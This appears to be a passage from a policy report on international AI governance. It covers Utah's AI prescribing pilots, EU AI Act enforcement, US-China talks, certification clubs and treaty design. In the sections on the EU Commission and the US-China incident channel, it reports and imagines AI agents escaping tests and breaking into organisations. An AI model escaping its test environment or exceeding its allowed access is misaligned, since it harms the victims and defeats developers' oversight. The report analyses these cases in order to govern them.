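Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The state let the trial continue but set up a joint working group with the board. It also tightened the requirement for moving to lighter review: Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs instead of 250 in total.

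On 5 October 2026 Utah approved a bolder trial, in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It can prescribe only creams and gels, and only to adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages:

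1. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. For a stage of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. A physician then reviews a sample each week.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians approve every prescription at first, but the last stage involves only monthly sampling. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, the company must have insurance or funds to cover harm by the AI, and patients can still sue. A patient harmed in Utah can therefore find someone to hold responsible within the state.

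Britain is moving more slowly. The day after Utah approved Nolla's trial, the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on medical AI (Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*). One was for staged authorisations named after the L-plates that learner drivers display (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). Patients had told the commission they wanted AI to support clinicians, not replace them.

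Suppose Britain allows nothing like Nolla's service for two years. Some British patients will wait longer for acne treatment and pay more for it, and British companies will have less experience than their foreign competitors. In return, British patients avoid the system's early mistakes, and their regulator can read Utah's published findings for free. Those findings may miss rare dangers. An error that seriously harms one patient in a thousand has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among 500 patients. Britain would gain by pooling its results with Utah's, but it can protect its patients without doing so.

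Companies look for friendly regulators. Doctronic's founders chose Utah partly because they thought its scheme for supervised trials was the most mature. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have advanced bills to license autonomous AI healthcare providers. This competition may tempt states to approve trials too easily. But approval in Utah doesn't give a company the right to treat patients in Idaho or Britain, so a cautious government can keep its own rule, though it loses some business.

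Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that a patchwork of state schemes is no substitute for national standards. American medical training varied wildly until the Flexner Report of 1910 prompted reforms, and states now license doctors on the basis of fairly consistent national requirements. Bressman wants something similar for AI, under a central authority. Utah's scheme also raises a legal doubt, because the state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration. These are good reasons for the federal government to act, but not for international regulation, since Britain and the United States license doctors separately and patients in both countries manage well enough.

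### Labels, data flows and lost jobs

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, call for two kinds of rule, and Utah adopted both in a 2026 law. The law lets people take legal action against anyone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent. Courts can enforce this without foreign help when the culprit is a classmate or a former partner, though an anonymous offender abroad may escape. The law also requires provenance data, a digital record that lets viewers tell whether an image came from a camera or an AI system.

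Provenance data needs a common format, which helps explain its strong rating from Dennis and colleagues. In C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others began developing in 2021, a camera or AI tool attaches a signed record of how it made the file. The viewer's software then checks the signature and detects later changes. Companies developed C2PA without a treaty, and governments can require its use at home. Even with a common format, a screenshot removes the record and anyone running an open-weight model can switch labelling off, so a missing label is weak evidence of how a file was made.

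Privacy law becomes harder to enforce when data leaves the country. The EU restricts transfers to countries whose data protection it has not judged adequate, and it can punish companies that need European customers. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European data was properly protected when staff in China viewed it. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs, has been much harder to punish. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after fines in France, Italy and Greece, but Clearview had no EU office from which to collect the money. An agreement between countries to enforce one another's fines would let regulators collect from such companies, and each country could keep its own privacy rules.

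Governments can soften job losses with retraining, unemployment pay and employment law. They have less control when the workers serve foreign customers. Nearly two million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services, and their government cannot order an American bank to keep using them. But exporters have always lost business to new technology, and states have rarely seen such losses as grounds for compensation. There is a better case for joint rules on tax.

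Suppose a company replaces staff with an AI service from a foreign developer. The staff earned 100 in wages, on which the state collected 30 in tax, and they find no other work. In the table, the service costs the developer 20 to provide, and both countries tax profits at 25 per cent.

| Price of the AI service | Tax on the company's extra profit | State's net loss | Tax it could recover from the developer's profit |
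|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

If competition keeps AI prices low, most of the gain stays with local companies, and the state can tax it without other countries' cooperation. If a few foreign developers can charge high prices, the state loses much more unless it can tax their profits too. A state that taxes those profits on its own may face retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Joint rules are also fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from much of it.

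### Universal rights and small states

If each country makes its own rules, a person's protection depends on where she lives. Critics object that human rights are universal, and that small states lack the staff and bargaining power to regulate the largest technology companies.

Under a universal right, every state has the same duty to people, but states can meet it through separate laws. The objection is much stronger when the government itself deploys the AI. Australians and Dutch people could use courts, the press and parliament to stop the benefit schemes that wronged them. People whose government uses AI to track dissidents cannot expect its regulators to help, so foreign pressure may be their only protection. Such a government is also the least likely to sign a treaty restraining it.

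Middle-income countries have shown that they can influence American developers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026, after people had used it to make sexual images of women and children, and restored access within weeks once they had promises of safeguards. A small country has less leverage than Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. If a country of half a million adopted a rule that would cost a developer €2 million to meet, and the developer earned €1 a year from each resident, the developer would rather leave than comply. If ten such countries had the same rule, the developer would earn €5 million a year from them and would comply. Small countries could adopt the same rule by copying one another's laws, but they would still need people able to investigate complaints.

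### The Council of Europe convention

Some states have answered these objections with a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires countries that join to protect privacy and equality, assess the risks of AI systems, and give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their rights (Council of Europe, 2024).

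The convention is not yet in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, twenty states (including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan) and the EU had signed it by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and would take effect at least three months later.

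The terms of the Council of Europe's AI convention suggest that the signatories wanted common principles but did not need common enforcement. Each country applies the principles in a way that suits its own legal system and may protect people more strongly than the convention requires. For private companies outside government work, a country can either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on its existing AI Act. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted this unequal treatment of public and private bodies, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a summary by CAIDP, which campaigns on AI policy.

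The convention could most help people endangered by their own government, since it fully covers public authorities. But it exempts activities that protect national security, and a government would probably claim that exemption for its surveillance of dissidents. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose fines, and any member can leave with about three months' notice.

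The convention encourages members to exchange information and cooperate, which could help small states. It also requires each member to have an independent overseer with enough expertise and money, but sets up no fund to pay for one. Andorra, which has fewer than 100,000 people and was among the first to sign, would have to find the experts itself or borrow them from a neighbour.

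## How many countries have to take part?

Agreement usually takes longer when more governments have to consent, as the slow progress of the Council of Europe's convention suggests. Each government can also ask for concessions, so a group should be as small as the problem allows. One government is enough for some AI problems. Others need the United States and China, a wider group of trading partners, or nearly every state.

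### One government

The United States can do a lot alone because it hosts many leading developers. The EU hosts few, so it relies mostly on extraterritorial regulation, which sets terms for access to its market of about 450 million people.

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the cloud-reporting example. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several ways:

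1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market probably matters more than its power to fine. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, including 20 in the EU, and a safeguard the Commission wants would cause a delay that costs it 5. The developer would rather pay a single fine of at most 3 than adopt the safeguard, but it would adopt the safeguard to avoid losing its European sales. If it expected the delay to cost 25 because a rival would overtake it, it would give up those sales instead. Control over market access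 therefore gives the EU strong leverage to require ordinary safeguards but little to require a long slowdown.

The agent break-ins are the first serious test of these powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether their agents had broken into any organisations in the EU. It is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Stanciuc summarises.

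It is unclear whether the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents broke out during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

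Both sides can find support in the text. Developers of the most capable models must assess risks that may stem from development, as well as from sale and use. The research exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but its drafters had planned trials in mind, and these developers had meant their agents to stay inside a simulation. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place.

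If the Commission wins, foreign victims gain a regulator that can demand evidence from American companies. If it loses, the EU can control models only as products, and only the host state can regulate what a developer does with a model before release. That would be a large gap, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months. Even if the Commission wins completely, its authority would not cover a developer with no European business, or an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights.

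### The American case against global governance

The US government thinks governments should regulate AI at home and international bodies should stay out of it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. President Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

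The administration set out its reasons in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On this view, a global body would slow the country that leads in AI and give its rivals a say over how it proceeds. There is also a democratic argument, that American voters can replace a Congress that passes a bad AI law but not the other parties to a treaty.

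Dean Ball, who later worked on the Action Plan at the White House, proposed a domestic alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model as long as they followed the rules.

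Ball argues that civil servants lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, and that courts decide slowly and unpredictably, after the harm has happened. Private bodies could hire specialists, revise standards quickly and compete to find better methods. The danger is that developers would pick the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for a favourable credit rating. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government supervise the certifiers and withdraw authorisation from any that are careless.

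Private bodies can also operate across borders without a treaty. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, have inspected ships of many nations for centuries, because insurers and cargo owners wanted to know which ships were sound. AI certifiers could grow the same way if insurers or large customers demanded certificates. But a certificate that protects its holder from American lawsuits is worth little to a Chinese company that has no assets in the United States and gives its models away.

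The American position is strongest where the United States hosts the developer or can exclude the product, and much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model. The administration's answer is to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps against cyberattacks if better models find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but it would help far less against a pathogen.

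### The United States and China

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover most of the leading developers, and the two countries have begun to talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to hold the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they established the dialogue, set its next round for November and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts in the article saw no breakthrough but valued the new working groups.

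Nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to go further and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that after agreeing to the incident channel in September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

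After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work. Neither account mentions an exchange on testing.

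If Bessent described the pledge correctly, it goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear launches, but it may constrain very little. If a general orders an attack by ten thousand drones, a human was involved in launching it, even if the drones then choose every target. The pledge is more useful for preventing a war that software starts by mistake, which neither government wants.

The incident channel has a similar purpose. Suppose that an American developer's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation, provided that three things happen:

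- the developer notices the escape and tells its own government quickly;
- American officials recognise the incident as one they should report;
- Chinese officials answer the call and believe what they hear.

None of these is assured. Identifying the responsible model can take days, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face, so a channel between governments will be slow unless national law makes developers report promptly. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

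The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a better-defined model. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention under which a state must notify any other state that its nuclear accident may affect. The notice must include details such as the time, place and likely cause. An AI equivalent could start with two members, but the victims of an escaped agent may live anywhere, and a channel between only the United States and China would not warn a hospital in Nairobi.

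The United States and China are also the only pair of countries that could slow frontier AI development for years, but they have hardly begun to work on this. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days earlier. An agreement is still possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while they were rivals. So far, though, the United States and China have set up a forum for negotiation but have not agreed to limit anything that either wants to build.

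A two-state deal would also do less about dangerous open-weight models than about the race. In the earlier example of five countries that might each allow publication, an agreement between only the United States and China would cut the yearly chance of a release from 41 to 27 per cent.

### A club with something to offer

A wider group needs a way to bring in countries that would rather stay out. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes using trade. Under its scheme, called jurisdictional certification, states would create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standards. It would certify whole countries and leave individual companies to national regulators.

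Members would enforce the scheme by refusing imports from uncertified countries if AI formed part of the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on such export restrictions. The import ban would add pressure on a country that has all the chips it needs but wants to sell cars, software or insurance abroad.

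The threat of exclusion from members' markets works better when the club is larger. Suppose that meeting the standards costs an outsider 3 a year, and that exclusion from every foreign market would cost it 10 a year. If the loss is proportional to the club's share of the world economy, the outsider joins once that share exceeds 30 per cent.

| Members of the club | Approximate share of world output | Outsider's loss if it stays out | Does it join? |
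|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 1.8 | No |
| United States | 26% | 2.6 | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 3.0 | Indifferent |
| United States and EU | 44% | 4.4 | Yes |

Every country that joins makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out, so a club may grow quickly after a slow start. In the same model, much depends on the largest economies. A club without the United States and China would struggle to reach the critical size. It would also have to ban imports from the two countries that host most frontier developers, which would probably hurt its members more than it hurt either country.

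The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is one of the models for the proposal. It has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, largely because it publishes lists of those that fall short. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that countries on the task force's "grey list" lose, on average, capital inflows worth 7.6 per cent of their output. But a government can pass the required laws and then hardly enforce them. An AI club would face the same problem, and inspectors would find it harder to judge how well a regulator supervises a training run than whether the law exists.

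Trade law might not block a certification club. A 1989 American law barred shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, judges at the World Trade Organization ruled against how the United States applied the law, because it treated exporting countries unequally and insisted on its own methods. They accepted a revised approach in 2001, after the United States agreed to recognise other methods that were equally effective. A certification club would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if it judged countries by results and admitted any that met the standard.

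Openness also matters politically. In November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive circles, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported. China could make the same objection to a certification club designed to keep it out, but this would be harder if China could qualify by meeting published criteria.

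Certification is poorly suited to two of the hardest cases, military AI and dangerous open-weight models. It covers civilian AI, so states would keep their military systems outside it. The threat of sanctions might deter a country from allowing the release of a dangerous open-weight model, but it could not undo a release.

### Every state: Geneva and Shanghai

In July 2026 governments started two very different bodies with global ambitions. The United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

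| | UN Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All UN members may, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners | 29 founding states, led by China |
| Subject | Non-military AI | Shared development, governance rules and technical standards |
| What it can decide | Nothing binding; its chairs publish a summary | Joint work among its members; it cannot bind other states |
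| Main strength | Nearly every government has a voice | Members who want to cooperate can start without the rest |
| Main weakness | One annual meeting with no power to act | Most rich countries and leading American developers are outside it |

The Dialogue can help states agree on terms and priorities, such as comparable ways to report incidents. The General Assembly asked the chairs of the second session, in 2027, to seek "common understandings" among governments, which would contribute to a wider UN review of digital policy. States would still have to turn any understanding into national law or a treaty.

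China's proposal for the new organisation included aligning countries' development plans, rules and technical standards while respecting their differences. That purpose suits the sharing of training courses, computing power and models in local languages. Asia Times (2026) describes the 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with China at a conference in Shanghai that month as mainly from the global South, where demand for such help is greatest. The organisation could also spread Chinese technical standards, which would help Chinese exporters. These activities would not give it control over a frontier developer in California, and nothing in the proposal suggested that it would restrain one in Hangzhou.

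China says it wants the UN to have the central role and is ready to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). These positions are compatible, because a government can discuss principles with 192 others, train officials with 28 and discuss military accidents with one. It would be a mistake to expect the UN to settle problems that only talks between two countries can.

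### Matching the group to the problem

The smallest useful group differs between AI problems, even those that involve the same models.

| Smallest group that could do most of the work | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| One host state | Escapes from its own developers' tests | Much basic safety research; AI services for its own public |
| United States and China | A race at the frontier; a war that software starts by mistake | A slower pace that gives safety research time |
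| About a dozen states with large data centres or capable developers | Undeclared training runs; open models with extreme capabilities | Shared expertise in difficult tests |
| A large trading club | Developers that move to lax countries | Certificates that many markets accept |
| Nearly all states | Gaps in the screening of DNA orders | Tests in neglected languages; data on diseases and crops |

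The countries that could manage a risk may still fail to do so. The United States, for example, can prevent most escapes from tests without help, but only if it chooses to regulate the tests. The states in the last row do not all have to join one treaty. Most companies that make DNA to order are in a limited number of countries, which could tighten their rules first. The other countries would matter more as the equipment became cheaper and suppliers appeared elsewhere.

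Autonomous weapons don't fit any row well. An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two largest military powers, but Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Israel and Iran all make capable drones. Each would want its enemies bound before it accepted limits itself, so several regional groups might be more practical than a global one.

### How soon would the group have to grow?

The third row of the table will grow as training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

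Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today, and that developers in many other countries could each raise $50 million. If the cost of training such a model halves every eight months, it will fall to $50 million, a twentieth of today's cost, in about three years, and those developers could then train one. Other estimates of the halving time give anything from under two years to about five. Better chips would shorten the wait, as would training a new model on an existing model's answers. Limits on chip sales could delay these developers but not prevent them from eventually training such a model.

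If somebody publishes a model's weights, a dangerous ability can spread to other countries far sooner, because open models trail the best closed models by only months. Today's frontier countries would therefore have to agree on rules for publishing weights before the ability appeared, and their agreement would delay the need for more countries to join by a few years at most.

A strict agreement between the United States and China would need new members sooner than a loose one. While the two keep advancing, other countries remain behind them, and defenders have access to better models than most attackers. If the two stopped for five years, developers elsewhere could catch up and overtake them. The United States and China would then have to admit those developers' countries to the agreement, restrain them by controlling chips, or resume development themselves. Even a three-year pause could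 be valuable for safety research, but a plan for a long pause has to include a plan for adding countries.

### Those without a vote

The United States and China have about 21 per cent of the world's people. If their governments alone decided how fast AI should advance, almost four in five people would live with the consequences of a decision in which their own governments had no say. They might face an accident that a stricter deal would have prevented, or lose access to cheap models because the deal was too strict. The same objection applies to the EU when it sets rules that foreign companies follow everywhere, and to the United States when it acts alone.

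The strength of the objection depends on what the two states agree to do. If they limit only their own developers, outsiders have no more reason to demand a vote than they had over the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Europeans had no vote on that treaty, and it made them safer. The objection is stronger if the two states use their control of chips or markets to stop others from developing what they already have. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, arguing that the treaty allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them.

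Giving every state a vote would not fully solve the problem either. A country of ten thousand people has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, and many governments do not represent the people they rule. Requiring every state's consent would also let the government most willing to risk other people's lives veto any rule. Waiting for universal agreement would affect people who have no say in the decision to wait.

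A small group of countries can start an agreement and let others join later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and more than a hundred other states signed it within months. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but the treaty still greatly reduced fallout. Rich countries controlled the Basel Committee for more than thirty years, writing bank rules that many other countries adopted without having a seat on it. The committee admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009, after the financial crisis had begun in the countries that wrote the rules.

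## When would international rules do more harm than good?

Even a well-chosen group of countries can adopt a joint rule that leaves them worse off than separate national rules would. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, less experimentation with rules, and long negotiations as drawbacks of coordination. With AI, a weak common standard may also displace stricter national ones, governments may commit to a rule before they understand the risk, and sharing information may spread dangerous knowledge.

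A country that joins a treaty gives up some of its freedom to change its policies later. A 1961 UN treaty limits cannabis to medical and scientific uses. When Canada legalised recreational use in 2018, the board that monitors the treaty said Canada was in breach. Canada kept the law and suffered no real penalty, so it lost little of that freedom in practice. The inspections and trade sanctions that would make an AI treaty effective would also take away more of that freedom.

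Joint rules can also prevent useful experiments. If a treaty had required a doctor to approve every prescription, Utah could not have tried AI prescribing and Britain could not have learned from the results. Suppose five countries each try a different way of regulating medical AI, and each approach has a 30 per cent chance of working well. The chance that at least one works is 83 per cent, and the other countries can then copy it. A single common rule would have only a 30 per cent chance. But this advantage depends on each failure harming only the country that tried the approach. If a country experiments by letting developers publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen, one failure harms every country.

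### Weak standards that displace strict ones

When every government must consent to an agreement, the least willing one has the most influence over its text. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce an AI agreement to the "lowest common denominator".

The earlier model of two countries, in which A alone would choose a safeguard level of 4 and B would choose 8, illustrates the possible loss. With half the value spilling over the border, separate rules produced a combined gain of 72. If A refuses to go above 4 and the treaty holds B to the same level, the gain falls to 56. If the treaty makes 4 a minimum instead, B stays at 8 and the gain stays at 72, so the treaty has no effect.

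An international standard can make stricter national rules harder to keep, even if it allows them. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The EU banned hormone-treated beef altogether. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require a country with stricter rules than the Codex standard to justify them scientifically, and in 1998 WTO judges ruled that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States responded with tariffs on European goods. If trade agreements treated an AI testing standard in the same way, a country that wanted stricter rules might have to produce evidence of a danger that nobody could yet measure.

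Vague principles constrain governments less than specific rules do. Roberts, Hine and colleagues point out in *Global AI governance* (2024) that every G20 member supports fairness in AI. The EU has applied that principle by moving to ban facial recognition, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. The main danger of such principles is that governments can cite them as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

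### How fast treaties move

Some treaties have taken months and others more than a decade.

| Agreement | Talks began | Governments adopted or signed it | It took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Uruguay Round trade agreements | September 1986 | April 1994 | January 1995 |
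| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |

Talks tend to slow down as more countries join them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while in the Uruguay Round, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Models' progress on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges between April and December 2026 showed how much AI can advance in even 8 months.

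A rule can therefore be out of date before it takes effect. Suppose states propose today to regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and need five years to negotiate and ratify the treaty. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, training a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models will by then take only about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve results by using more compute when a model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

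Researchers also disagree on the right threshold today. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal has the parties review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months.

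A treaty is usually harder to correct than a national law, because more governments have to consent. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons only in 2016. National laws are slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models.

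The Montreal Protocol also has a faster procedure than formal amendment. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. Hydrofluorocarbons were not already covered, so adding them required a formal amendment. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to update its thresholds and required tests. Cihon and colleagues also suggest periodic renegotiation and rules that expire unless the parties renew them.

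Waiting until the risks are clear also has a drawback. The UN's scientific panel warned in July that the chance to write common rules may not last, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). A flexible treaty written early may be better than a precise one written late, if its members can change it in practice.

### Leaks through sharing

In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their work on centrifuges for enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed by a Dutch subcontractor, gained access to German designs that the partners had shared. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

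AI secrets can be easier to use than centrifuge designs. A. Q. Khan still needed factories and years of work to use the designs he stole, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspections could expose weights, algorithms and training data unless they are designed with great care. Countries can lower the risk by sharing the results of dangerous tests but not the methods, though each must then trust results it cannot reproduce.

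### One central body or many

Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to see whether one global institution should govern AI. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A single central body has more power than several separate ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. One body also costs its members less, which helps small states that cannot send experts to dozens of meetings. But central bodies are slow to create and hard to reform, and companies that want to capture the regulator have only one to influence. A body that needs every major power to join may also have to weaken its rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the American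 president could join without Senate approval, and the United States still withdrew later.

The historical evidence on having several institutions is mixed. States can choose the institution that suits them. Rich countries used this to move talks on intellectual property to the WTO over the objections of developing countries, but campaigners also used it to get a ban on landmines after the usual forum had stalled. Separate institutions can also come to work together. Many separate trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

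Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They give examples of what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Roberts and colleagues favour strengthening existing institutions over creating a new central one. They describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems, so talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, need little coordination with technical standards for business. Different AI problems also need different groups of countries, so a single body would have the wrong membership for many of them.

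Fragmentation also does harm, and the harm may be growing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN forum that is making progress while China tries to build an alternative structure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*, Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, finds it "much more difficult to reach consensus" in a more fragmented world. If rival blocs adopt incompatible tests, developers elsewhere will have to pass both.

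### Agreements that nobody can check

A state that obeys an agreement nobody can verify may be worse off than it would be with no agreement. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that takes care to build safe AI while its rivals do not. It weakens its own industry and still faces the dangers of its rivals' systems.

International rules can do more harm than good when a country secretly breaks them, as the earlier prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B shows. Without an agreement to be careful, A gets 4. With one, A gets 6 if both countries keep it, but only 2 if B secretly breaks it. A therefore expects to gain from joining only if it thinks the chance of B cheating is below one half.

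Even imperfect inspections can change this. If A resumes fast development as soon as inspectors catch B cheating, both end up with 4. B gets 6 if it complies and 8 if it cheats undetected, so if inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, B can expect 8 − 4*d* from cheating. B therefore does better by complying if *d* is above one half, even without any other penalty. This assumes that inspectors catch B before it gains a lasting advantage, which may be difficult if AI is advancing quickly.

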